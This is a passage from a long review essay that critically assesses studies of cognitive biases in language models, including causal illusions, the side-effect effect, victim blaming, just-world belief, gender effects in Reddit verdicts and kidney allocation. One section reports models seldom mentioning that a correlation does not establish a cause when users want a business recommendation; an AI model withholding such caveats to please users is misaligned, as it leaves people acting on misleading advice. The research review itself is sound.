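Models were more lenient towards spiritual language in Guan's other studies. People in 24 countries had rated obscure, empty statements as more credible when a scientist made them (4.34 out of 7) than when a spiritual guru did (3.69). The models tended to rate the guru's statements as more credible, unless Guan reworded the statements in the vocabulary of physics. In another study, the models played the parts of real survey participants and were told that a trusted expert had called the mechanism behind one of their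 beliefs a mystery. The real participants' confidence in a religious belief fell by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. The models' confidence hardly changed for religious beliefs but fell by at least a point for scientific ones.

These models do not attribute a fever to spirits by default. However, they seem to accept weaker explanations once a conversation is already about religion, which could matter for users who see signs in coincidences. Disbelief in spirits also does not rule out seeing purpose in events, since Banerjee and Bloom found that many non-believers still see purpose in the events of their lives.

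### Intention and the careless chairman

The best-known demonstration of the side-effect effect is Joshua Knobe's vignette about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells him that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profits. The programme goes ahead and the environment is harmed. In the other version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent. More people say that he harmed the environment intentionally than say that he helped it intentionally.

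The effect shows that a bad result can influence what people say about intention. Unlike the case of a falling tree, however, the story has a real agent who knew what would happen. Philosophers also disagree about whether the asymmetry is an error. It may be sensible to describe the two chairmen's conduct differently, because the one who goes ahead with the harmful programme disregards a reason to stop, and the other has no such reason.

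In an early test of this story, reported in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), GPT-3.5 gave the helpful chairman "a lot of praise" in 516 of 520 runs and the harmful one "a lot of blame" in every run. Because a model's answers can be this uniform, hundreds of runs of one model are a poor substitute for hundreds of people.

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested whether language models judge harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones. The researchers used 80 short scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally. The researchers collected 283 ratings per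 scenario from each model, varying the randomness of the sampling to get a spread of answers. They tested each model both as a base model and after post-training.

| | Gap in base model | Harmful, after post-training | Helpful, after post-training | Gap after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
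| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
| People | | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

Every post-trained model rated harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones. The gap between the two ratings was 3.15 for humans, about half that for the Llama and Mistral models, and almost twice that for the largest Gemma. The human figure is a rough reference point because it comes from only 22 people, who rated 20 of the 80 scenarios. The gap grew with model size in Gemma but was about the same in the two Llama models. It grew between the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma because the rating for help fell by more than two points, while the rating for harm stayed near the top of the scale.

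Raimondi and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the effect. But the base models may have barely responded to the stories and just produced plausible numbers, which would also explain why their average ratings for both kinds of story lay between about 3.5 and 5.6. A base model that doesn't treat the text as a question to answer can't show much of an effect in either direction.

The researchers also looked for the effect in the models' activations, the numbers that each layer of a network updates and passes to the next. The average activations for harmful and helpful stories were nearly the same at every layer of the base models, but differed clearly in the middle and late layers of the post-trained models.

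To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers gave the same story to the base and post-trained versions of a model. At one layer, they replaced the post-trained version's activations with the base version's, then ran the remaining layers. They repeated this for each layer. Replacing activations at the most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to zero in Llama 8B, from 1.67 to zero in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 9B.

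Average scores on four general tests dropped by about one percentage point or less after such a swap. However, Mistral's score on one of them, TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, fell from 56% to 46%.

The swap shows that the later layers don't produce the effect on their own. This is weaker than Raimondi and colleagues' claim that the effect is localised in specific layers. Replacing the activations at one layer also discards whatever the earlier post-trained layers contributed to them, so the later layers process the base model's representation of the story. The effect may therefore still have built up gradually over many layers.

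### Testing for causes that are not there

Psychologists test the illusion of causality with a contingency task. Participants see a series of cases, such as patients who did or did not take a pill and who did or did not recover. Contingency measures how much the supposed cause changes the probability of the outcome:

contingency = P(outcome given cause) − P(outcome without cause)

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, illustrate the task with 200 patients:

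| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take the pill | 40 | 60 |

Of the 100 patients who took the pill, 40 recovered, so the first probability is 0.40. Of the 100 who did not take it, 40 also recovered, so the second is 0.40. The contingency is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0, so the records give no reason to think the pill works. People who look only at the top row may still be impressed by the 40 who took it and recovered.

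Carro and colleagues wrote 1,000 medical scenarios with zero contingency, each listing 20 to 100 patients. They gave each scenario to GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten times. The model played a doctor or medical researcher and rated the treatment from 0 (non-effective) to 100 (totally effective), with 50 labelled "quite effective". It had to reply with only a number.

The median ratings were about 76 for GPT-4o-mini, 50 for Claude and 45 for Gemini, although Gemini's median is listed as 50 in a summary table in the paper. Gemini gave the correct answer of zero in 20.5% of cases, Claude in 4.6% and GPT-4o-mini in none.

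Knowledge from training doesn't explain these ratings. Some scenarios used real treatments, such as paracetamol for fever, and what a model had learned in training could justify a high rating. Others used invented names, such as the medicine Glimber for a disorder called Drizzlemorn, or left the treatment unnamed. Ratings for the invented and unnamed treatments were no lower than for the real ones, and if anything slightly higher.

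The order of the records may have affected the ratings. The example list in the paper has 32 patients, and the first 13 all took the medicine and recovered. The other 19 were 13 who took it and did not recover, and six who did not take it, three of whom recovered. The recovery rate is therefore 50% in both groups. The paper's tally of this list gives different counts, but also equal recovery rates. Carro and colleagues suggest that early successes could raise the ratings, but they did not vary the order.

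### Whether the rating scale produces the illusion

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme numbers on a 0 to 100 scale. The correct answer in this task is 0, so any higher answer counts as an illusion of causality. The instruction to give no explanation also prevented the models from writing out the two recovery rates, which is the obvious way to solve the problem.

An earlier paper with the same main title, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024), helps in judging this objection. It tested the same models on 100 superstitions. An item might begin with the saying that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Two invented believers then give accounts that undermine it. In the first, the bad luck seems to have started before the mirror broke, and in the second, it has a more ordinary explanation.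 The model then estimates, again on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely the outcome is given the supposed cause.

The median answers were 60 for GPT-4o-mini, 30 for Claude and 10 for Gemini. Because Claude and Gemini often answered well below 50, a tendency to answer near 50 cannot fully explain their medical ratings. All three models still rarely answered zero (1%, 3% and 8% of the time, respectively).

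But zero was not clearly the right answer to the superstition items. Models were asked for the probability of bad luck given a broken mirror, which is only the first term in the formula for contingency. Bad luck also happens to people whose mirrors are intact. A model that estimated a 30% chance of bad luck with or without a broken mirror would show no superstition.

The 2024 paper also included a task without a scale. The models wrote headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about meaningless correlations, and the researchers counted how many headlines claimed or suggested a cause. When the models wrote as journalists, the share was 17.5% for Claude, 28.9% for Gemini and 35.4% for GPT-4o-mini. An earlier study had found this kind of exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people. The models still showed the illusion on this task, but they were much closer to the human level than when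 they answered on a scale.

The scale probably explains much of Claude's and Gemini's medical ratings. It explains GPT-4o-mini's poorly, since 76 is well above the middle of the scale and this model also wrote the most causal headlines under the journalist prompt. Measuring the scale's influence would have required scenarios in which the treatment did work. A model that rated useless medicines at 50 and effective ones at 90 would be responding to the records but using the scale badly, while a model that rated both at 50 would be ignoring the records.

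### Results on newer models

There appear to be no published results for newer models on the 1,000 medical scenarios. Related tests suggest that current models can do the calculation but don't always reason as carefully when a question is informal.

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested models on formal questions that state which things affect which and give the relevant probabilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 55.5% of them correctly, GPT-5.2 answered 91.7% and GPT-5.5 answered 94.7%. The two newer models should have little trouble subtracting one recovery rate from another if they recognise that the question requires it.

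Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, tested nine models and about 100 people per task on less formal problems. In one task, participants read about two communities and chose a teammate from one of them. The larger community had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4. Good deeds made up 69% of the total in both, so a person's community did not predict good conduct. People chose the smaller community 46% of the time, compared with 12% for GPT-5.2 and an average of 15% across the models.

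This choice is easier to defend than the researchers suggest. The participant has to pick one community, and a cautious person might prefer the larger because twice as much evidence supports its good record. When both communities had the same number of deeds, GPT-5.2's preference shrank considerably, and it chose the originally smaller one 41% of the time. But in another version, the larger community had a slightly worse record than the smaller (67% good deeds against 69%), and GPT-5.2 still chose the smaller one only 31% of the time. Caution is a weaker justification in that case, though a difference of two or three points is easy to overlook.

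In another task, participants rate how strongly two events are connected, from 1 to 7, with 4 labelled "uncertain". In one scenario, a coworker's emails surge before a promotion decision, and in the other, business owners' visits precede price rises. People averaged 4.34 and GPT-3.5 averaged 4.44, but GPT-5 averaged 5.54 and GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their average, but it was still 11% above the human average.

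This experiment has the kind of control that the medical study lacked. When the researchers reversed the order of events, so that the promotion decision came before the emails, GPT-5.2's rating fell to 2.55. When they added records showing that the coworker had influenced the committee, it rose to 6.98. The model clearly responded to the evidence, but it rated the ambiguous case much closer to the proven one than to "uncertain".

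Whether 4 is the correct rating is debatable, since a burst of emails before a decision is some evidence of a connection. The test also used only two scenarios. Still, people who read the same stories were considerably more cautious. This test comes closest of all the tests on causes to testing the belief that nothing is a coincidence, because a connection between the events would mean that people had secretly arranged something.

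How cautious models are about inferring causes also depends heavily on the purpose of the question. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, six sets of business data in which a correlation did not establish a cause. For example, firms that had adopted AI had lower labour costs, but they may also have differed in size and industry. Okumura counted an answer as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation of this kind. When asked for an academic examination of causal relationships, the models gave cautious answers 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. When asked for management advice based on the same data, they did so 7% to 18% of the time.

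The academic prompt practically asked for the caution Okumura was measuring, so the high figures are less informative than the low ones. Nearly all the cautious answers to practical prompts came from the one scenario in which the user asked "How should we judge this?" In the other five, where the user wanted a recommendation or a way to present one, only one of 200 answers was cautious. When asked in one sentence to reconsider the matter in terms of causal relationships, each model gave cautious answers 73% to 100% of the time. The models could evidently spot the problem, but they seldom mentioned it to users who wanted help with a plan.

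The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models tended to report causal relations between events in a text where none existed. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025) tested how models, including some that reason before answering, form hypotheses from data, and concluded that they tend to see order where there is none.

### How false causes may lead to purposes

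When a model overrates a useless medicine, it makes a mistake about causes, but not necessarily about purpose. There is evidence that the two tendencies are connected in people. Ongchoco, Castiello and Corlett (2023), in *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations*, ran three experiments with 200 people each. They measured belief in purpose with a survey about pairs of unrelated events, in which participants rated from 1 to 5 how far the first event had happened for a purpose. In one pair, a power cut during a storm forces you to do a big job by hand, and you then get a raise.

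The same people played an allergist who has to work out which foods make a patient ill. They first learned that one food, say peaches, caused a reaction. Then they saw the patient eat peaches with a new food, say rice, and have the same reaction. Peaches already account for the reaction, so there is no reason to suspect the rice. Psychologists call this blocking, because what someone already knows blocks them from forming a new and unnecessary association. People who block poorly suspect the rice anyway.

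In a second version of the task, participants first learned that two harmful foods together cause a stronger reaction. They could then deduce that the rice was harmless, since the reaction had not become stronger. This version relies more on explicit reasoning, while the simpler one relies more on learned association.

People who blocked poorly in the simpler version saw more purpose in random events, but performance in the rule-based version did not independently predict belief in purpose. Ongchoco and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model of learning to each person's answers. In the simpler version, people who saw more purpose had larger prediction errors, the gaps between what they expected and what happened. The researchers suggest that these people find ordinary events surprising, and therefore significant, and then look for a purpose in them.

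This would explain how people go from seeing a false cause to seeing a purpose. Someone who notices the power cut and the raise together may associate them and then give the association a meaning, such as "it happened so that I could prove myself". However, the evidence is only correlational, so it does not justify "driven by" in the paper's title. The relationship was also modest, and performance on the two versions of the task was correlated. The survey covered only events, so the account may not extend to objects such as pointy rocks.

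Whether language models show a similar pattern is uncertain. The participants learned from one meal at a time and had their expectations corrected after each, whereas a model in the medical study received all the patients in a single prompt, and its network did not change as it read them. No study appears to have measured belief in false causes and belief in purpose in the same model. An experimenter could do this by giving several models both the medical scenarios and items like the one about the missed ferry. If the human pattern carried over, the models that gave useless medicines the highest ratings would also be the most likely to answer that the woman missed her ferry so that she would meet her employer.

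## Explaining success, failure and injury

A model can list the causes of an event correctly and still give one too much weight. Suppose a cyclist slips on wet leaves and breaks her wrist. She was riding rather fast, and the council had not swept the path for weeks. If a model attributes the fall only to her speed, it favours an internal cause. If it adds that the injury was her fault, it blames the victim. Its answer expresses a just-world belief only if it also states that she deserved a broken wrist.

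A preference for internal causes, victim blaming and the belief that people deserve their outcomes can each occur in a model without the others. For example, a model might explain a woman's fall by her poor balance without blaming her, because she did not choose to have poor balance. Researchers have tested models for the first two, but hardly at all for the third.

Responsibility and blame also differ. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 models about each separately. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike as an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader picks the one where workers are cleaning. He and the soldier under him know about the workers, but the general does not. All three helped cause the workers' injuries. Their responsibility depends on what they could have foreseen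 and prevented, while their blame depends on their excuses, such as the soldier's orders.

The models' answers agreed only partly with those of two psychology experts, and larger models agreed more. Yu and colleagues also found signals in the models' activations for some of the factors in theories of human blame. Strengthening or weakening these signals moved the verdicts in the direction the theories predict. The artillery questions are about the people who may have caused the harm, not the injured workers, so they do not test for victim blaming.

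### Effort, ability, difficulty and luck

Attribution theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider introduced in 1958, describes how people explain behaviour and its results. Bernard Weiner later applied it to success and failure, with effort and ability as the internal causes and task difficulty and luck as the external ones.

Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, used these four causes to test language models. They had GPT-4o write 400 templates about successes and failures in ten areas of life, including education, sport and healthcare. By filling in different names and identities, they produced about 140,000 prompts. A prompt might state that Amina failed her programming class and offer four reasons, which correspond to low effort, low ability, a difficult task and bad luck. The researchers recorded how probable the model made each answer and combined the four figures:

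d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

Suppose a model assigns low effort a probability of 0.45, low ability 0.15, difficulty 0.30 and bad luck 0.10. Then d = (0.45 + 0.15) − (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.20, so the model leans slightly towards internal causes. A score of 1 would mean that it assigned all the probability to internal causes, and −1 that it assigned all of it to external ones. When the score is positive, the model's explanations credit people for their successes and blame them for their failures.

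The score would still be 0.20 if the model had given effort 0.15 and ability 0.45. It therefore loses information that is important for judging whether someone deserved an outcome. Many people would say that a student who never opened the textbook deserved to fail, but few would say so of one who worked hard and lacked the talent. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not separate causes a person can control from those she can't.

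The three models tested were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Overall, they tended to explain success by effort or ability and failure by difficulty or luck. This generous pattern is the opposite of what a strong belief that people earn their failures would produce. But the models differed considerably. Aya Expanse 8B, the smallest, tended to explain both successes and failures by difficulty or luck. Qwen 32B and Llama 3.3 70B relied most on effort and least on difficulty, although Qwen also often explained failures by luck.

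The paper contradicts itself about the largest model. Its appendix compares three sizes of Llama and reports that the 1B version leaned more toward external causes when explaining failure, while the 70B version did so when explaining success. If the appendix is right, the generous pattern reverses in larger versions of Llama, and the largest gives people less credit for their successes and blames them more for their failures. This makes it hard to generalize about models.

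A preference for internal causes is also not necessarily an error here, because the prompts leave out how hard anyone worked and how difficult the task was. Someone who wins a national mathematics competition almost certainly has ability. Comparing answers to prompts that differ in one detail is more informative.

In one such comparison, Raj and colleagues added a second person with the same outcome. When both people failed, all three models attributed the first person's failure to effort or ability more than when that person failed alone. The shift should have gone the other way, because a second student failing the same exam makes it more likely that the exam was hard. This result is the study's best evidence that models give too much weight to internal causes, although naming a second student may also have led the models to compare the two.

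### Differences between social groups

Raj and colleagues also varied the person's gender, nationality, race and religion. They conclude that marginalised groups receive less credit for success and more blame for failure. Some of their results fit this. For example, when the researchers paired people of different races, Qwen tended to attribute East Asian people's successes to external causes.

Other results do not fit this pattern. Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more internal explanations than men from the same groups. Models often blamed French and German people for their failures, and in the paired prompts they also blamed White people for theirs. The paper notes that this last result runs counter to real differences in power.

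For people presented alone, the study tested whether each group's score differed from zero. Between 78% and 89% of these tests were significant after a correction for the number of tests, but they don't compare one group with another. If men and women both scored 0.3, both tests could be significant even though the model treated the two groups identically. The results show that models lean one way or the other for most groups, but not how large the differences between groups are.

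### Credit and blame in a team

In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues gave ten models the facts about effort and ability that the prompts in *Talent or Luck?* leave out. The models were told about pairs of contestants who try to lift a box together. Each contestant has a strength, the most force they can exert, and an effort, the share of that strength they use. Each contestant contributes a force equal to their strength multiplied by their effort.

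Suppose the box needs a force of 6. Ana has a strength of 2 and tries as hard as she can, so she contributes 2. Ben has a strength of 8 and uses a quarter of it, so he also contributes 2. Their combined force is only 4, and the box stays on the ground. Someone who assigns blame by force will blame them equally, while someone who assigns it by effort will mostly blame Ben, who could have lifted the box alone.

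People's ratings in an earlier experiment depended on how hard each contestant tried and how much harder they could have tried. Most of the models' ratings followed force. The difference appeared mainly when the lift failed, since even small models gave credit for successes much as people did. Larger models came closer to people on failures too, but force usually still explained their answers better.

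This test of blame suggests one way models could treat bad luck as fault without any belief in a just world. Ana could not have done more, but a model that judges by force blames her for lacking strength. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may judge differently.

### Drivers who crash

In road safety research, victim blaming means holding the injured person responsible while neglecting employers, road design and the law. *Victim Blaming Bias in Traffic Accidents Using Large Language Models* (Oguz, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tests two models for this bias with 144 short crash reports. In each report, a driver hits a tree after using a phone, speeding or going 16 hours without rest. Oguz also varied whether the driver died or suffered a spinal cord injury, the driver's age and gender, whether the city was in a country with safe or dangerous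 roads, and whether the trip was private or a food delivery.

Oguz gave all 144 reports to both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, for a total of 288 sets of responses. In each conversation, Oguz first asked how to prevent similar crashes and who should do it, then asked who was most responsible. Finally, Oguz asked the model to rate responsibility from 1 to 5 at six levels, from government policy down to the driver and the equipment.

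The prevention answers contained 2,561 suggestions, and about 90% of them were for governments, employers, technology companies or others besides the driver. When asked who was most responsible, however, the models named the driver in all 144 private trips. For deliveries, they named the company in 100 cases out of 144:

| What the delivery driver had done | Company most responsible | Driver most responsible |
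|---|---|---|
| Worked for 16 hours | 48 | 0 |
| Exceeded the speed limit | 41 | 7 |
| Used a phone | 11 | 37 |

Oguz concludes that the models adapt their analysis to what the question seems to call for, instead of applying one consistent theory of accidents. Oguz calls this "compliance-based attribution" and concludes that the models do not blame victims in the traditional sense. They give a broad survey of the system when a user asks about prevention, but name a single culprit when asked who is responsible.

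The results support the description better than the criticism in it. The natural answer to the first question is a list of everyone who could help, while the second allows only one name, so a good safety engineer would also answer them differently. To show that the models comply with users at the expense of consistency, Oguz would have needed to repeat the same question with different hints about the answer the user wanted.

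The shift in blame from driver to company also has a plausible reason. The private reports mention no company, whereas in some delivery reports the driver was rushing to finish a delivery on time or had worked 16 hours straight. Oguz calls the shift "context-driven scapegoating", but an employer who lets a driver work that long does share responsibility for the crash.

The thesis gives better evidence that models neglect circumstances. Whether a crash happened in Stockholm or Nairobi made almost no difference to the answers, although the road death rate is 2.1 per 100,000 people in Sweden and 28.2 in Kenya. An expert would at least consider the state of the roads. Still, the reports name the city but give no details about the road except, in some cases, that it curved.

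All 144 drivers had done something dangerous, such as steering around a barrier and past a warning sign, so naming them as responsible is often correct. To test whether models blame people who did nothing wrong, Oguz would have needed a matching set of reports about careful drivers. Oguz also did not ask whether any driver deserved to be hurt or was a bad person. The thesis therefore tests how models assign responsibility, but only partly tests victim blaming.

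In one small group of reports, blame did depend on whether the crash was fatal. When a delivery driver had used a phone, DeepSeek named the company in nine of 12 fatal crashes but only one of 12 non-fatal ones. The more severe outcome moved blame away from the victim. In an early psychological study that Oguz cites, people did the opposite and held the person involved more responsible when the consequences were worse.

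### The moral character of victims

Lerner and Simmons found that observers thought less of a woman whose suffering they could not stop. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested five models for the opposite tendency, the virtuous victim effect, where people are seen as more moral because someone has wronged them. In the main story, a student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. The models rated Lucia's trustworthiness and moral character, and Liu combined these ratings into a score out of 9.

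| Model | Classmate returns the iPad | Classmate breaks the iPad | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 7.9 | 8.8 | +0.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 6.5 | 7.9 | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.2 | 8.7 | +0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.7 | 7.4 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 8.0 | +1.9 |

All five models rated Lucia more highly when she was a victim. In the human study that Liu used for comparison, the difference was 0.5 points, so four of the models showed a larger effect than people did. Lucia behaves identically in both versions, and a classmate's carelessness is not evidence that she is honest. The models therefore made an error, but it was the reverse of victim derogation.

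Liu's second story was about a sexual assault. People in the earlier research rated the victim about one point higher than a woman who had not been assaulted, but the difference nearly disappeared if the victim had first consented to intimacy and then asked the man to stop. Liu reports that the models did not penalise the victim for her earlier consent. The evidence is thin because only the two ChatGPT models gave usable ratings for both versions of the assault. They gave 9.0 out of 9 each time, and a difference could not have shown up at the top of the scale. Claude refused to rate either victim.

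The iPad result is clearer, but it comes from one story, for which each model gave ten valid answers per version. It also does not show that models lack the human tendency to derogate victims, which written stories often don't bring out in people either. The models erred in the same direction as people who read about a wronged student, but by a larger amount.

Although Liu's subject is help for judges, Liu did not ask models to sentence the offender in this part of the study, so we still don't know whether a higher opinion of the victim leads a model to recommend a harsher punishment. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to expect effects on blame. It tested whether changes to a narrator's account of a conflict altered models' verdicts. Describing the narrator as a repeated victim was the most effective of the additions meant to shift blame to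 the other person. Open self-justification instead raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

### Gender in everyday conflicts

People on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 11,270 of these posts, all about conflicts between two people, with each of the four combinations of genders. Four models, including GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.1 70B, then judged whether the writer was at fault.

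In one post, the writer refuses to move near a partner's university because the degree does not seem worth the extra rent and debt. If the writer is a man, all four models find him not at fault when the partner is his boyfriend, but three of the four find him at fault when the partner is his girlfriend.

Changing one person's gender altered 5% to 19% of verdicts, depending on the model, and 64% to 73% of the altered verdicts favoured the woman. This was partly leniency towards women who wrote the posts, since making the writer a woman lowered the odds of a verdict against her by 9% to 52%. Making the other person a woman had a larger effect, multiplying the odds of a verdict against the writer by 2.7 to 9.2.

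These multiples make the effect sound larger than it was in practice. They describe the change in odds for a given post, and for most posts the verdict was not close. Changes in favour of women outnumbered changes against them by only 1.7% to 5.2% of all comparisons. The effect could still matter a great deal in close cases, which are presumably the ones where people most want a second opinion.

Some of the altered verdicts were random, since the models sometimes changed their answer when asked again about the same post. But random changes should favour men and women equally often, and these did not. Replacing a male writer's boyfriend with a girlfriend also turns a gay couple into a straight one. This cannot explain the whole effect, because the same replacement for a female writer turns a straight couple into a lesbian one, and it also made verdicts against the writer more likely.

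Oguz found no comparable effect of gender on who was judged most responsible for a crash, but the models blamed every private driver, so gender could not have made a difference.

Sharma and colleagues' study tests how the blame that models assign in Reddit quarrels depends on who the people are. It shows that a detail with no bearing on the writer's conduct can change the verdict, which is the kind of effect an experimenter testing just-world belief would look for. The study does not test that belief directly, because the second person in a quarrel is not always a victim and the models did not have to say what anyone deserved. When the models were asked further questions, changing the second person's gender could alter how sympathetic, reasonable, harmed or in need of protection they judged that person to be. These changes differed between models, so they do not provide a single explanation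 for the effect.

### The Belief in a Just World Scale

Psychologists measure just-world belief directly with questionnaires. One version of the Belief in a Just World Scale has six statements to the effect that people generally get what they deserve. Respondents rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), so totals range from 6 to 36.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, had models complete this scale to test whether they could stand in for human respondents. The 85 human participants had completed the scale and a measure of their gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. Models then had to predict each person's answers. Depending on the condition, the models received no personal details, only age and gender, or a fuller profile that included education, income and politics. Cummins combined these conditions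 with nine models, several settings for randomness or reasoning effort, and three ways of presenting the questions, for a total of 252 configurations.

The simulated just-world scores predicted the real ones poorly, with correlations ranging from −0.24 to 0.40. Just-world belief had a correlation of 0.26 with racial preference among the real participants, and anywhere from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. GPT-3.5 came closest to the real figure, at 0.24, when it received a full profile, answered one question at a time and ran at a randomness setting of 1. The correlation was zero at a setting of 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

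Even perfect predictions would have measured what the models know about people, not how the models themselves would answer questions about whether people get what they deserve. A model that disagreed with every statement on the scale could still predict that a wealthy, conservative man of 60 would score 30 out of 36. Bad predictions do not reveal a model's own view either, since age, income and politics may be weak clues to whether a person believes that the world is just.

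The configurations without personal details are closer to a direct test, but the task was still to produce a participant's answers. With randomness set to zero, some models gave the same answers for all 85 people. Cummins left these cases out of the correlations because the answers did not vary. The data are public, so another researcher could look up how high those repeated scores were.

No published study appears to report how a model scores on this scale when it answers as an ordinary assistant. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) cites several papers on just-world scales, but it studies how reliably models answer psychological questionnaires, not whether they believe in a just world. A direct test would take little work, though it would need reversed statements as well as the originals to account for yes-no bias.

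The closest available evidence from models' self-reports is the survey by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, in which all eight models described the sociopolitical order as unjust. This is evidence against the models holding one form of just-world belief, that society already gives people what they deserve. It does not settle whether they hold other forms, since someone who considers the courts and the tax system unjust may still believe that accidents mostly happen to bad people.

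## Whether responsibility decides who gets scarce help

A model can blame a driver for a crash without taking any view on how much help the driver should get. But in decades of attribution research, people have tended to see those who caused their own misfortune as less deserving of help. The link between blame and help matters most when there is not enough help for everyone, because giving it to one person then means refusing it to another.

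### Two patients and one kidney

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested whether language models give lower priority to people they judge responsible for needing scarce help. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. The cases came from two experiments in *Should Responsibility Affect Who Gets a Kidney?* (Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2024), so the models' answers could be compared with people's.

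In the first experiment, two patients need a kidney transplant, and the one who does not get it will probably die within a year. They are alike except that one drinks heavily, abuses drugs, smokes or eats badly, which can contribute to kidney failure. The patient with this habit is denied the kidney because of it, and the other patient gets the kidney. Respondents rate from 1 (definitely no) to 5 (definitely yes) whether the patient with the habit is responsible for the habit, for the kidney failure and for not being selected.

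| Responsible for | People | All models | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The habit | 4.42 | 4.43 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| The kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Not being selected | 3.56 | 3.37 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

Models and people gave nearly identical ratings of the patient's responsibility for the habit. Models with reasoning also matched people on the other two questions, while models without it attributed somewhat less responsibility. If the patient had given up the habit after the diagnosis, the rating of responsibility for not being selected fell by 0.89 points among models and 0.79 among people.

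In the second experiment, respondents allocate the kidney themselves. The patient with the habit has now given it up, a doctor thinks a relapse is unlikely, and both patients have the same life expectancy and prospects of recovery. These details are meant to remove medical reasons for preferring one patient, leaving past conduct as the only difference between them. Respondents can choose either patient or decide randomly.

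People gave the kidney to the patient without the habit 67.6% of the time and to the patient with it 3.2% of the time, and otherwise decided randomly. The models decided randomly in 82.6% of trials. They chose the patient without the habit in 9.4% of trials with reasoning and 24.7% without reasoning. But Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the habit and never decided randomly, while GPT-5.4 mini chose the patient with the habit about a fifth of the time.

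Hosseini and colleagues call this the judgment-consequence gap. Models judge patients responsible much as people do, but don't use that to decide who gets the kidney. The models also rated it more unfair than people did to base the decision on the habit (5.61 versus 3.90 on a scale from 1 to 7).

### Knowledge of the risk

The second experiment also varied what the patients had known. Some respondents read that both patients knew the habit could cause kidney failure, some that neither knew but both could easily have found out, and some that neither knew nor could easily have found out. The table compares the first and last of these conditions, with ratings from 1 to 7 averaged over drinking, drugs and smoking.

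| | People: patient knew | People: no easy access | Models: patient knew | Models: no easy access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the habit | 5.95 | 5.93 | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| Responsible for the kidney failure | 5.39 | 4.98 | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| At fault for not getting the kidney | 5.17 | 4.57 | 3.82 | 1.45 |
| Unfair to decide by the habit | 3.81 | 3.96 | 5.30 | 6.21 |
| Kidney to the patient without the habit | 71% | 62% | 24.2% | 7.5% |

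The best evidence for the gap comes from cases in which the patient knew the risk. Models held this patient at least as responsible for the habit as people did, and nearly as responsible for the disease, but they preferred the other patient only about a third as often as people did.

The models were also much less willing than people to say that the patient was at fault for not getting the kidney. In Chan and colleagues' analysis, the patient's access to information affected people's allocations almost entirely through their judgments of fault. The models therefore disagree with people both about the allocation and about a judgment that seems to guide how people make it.

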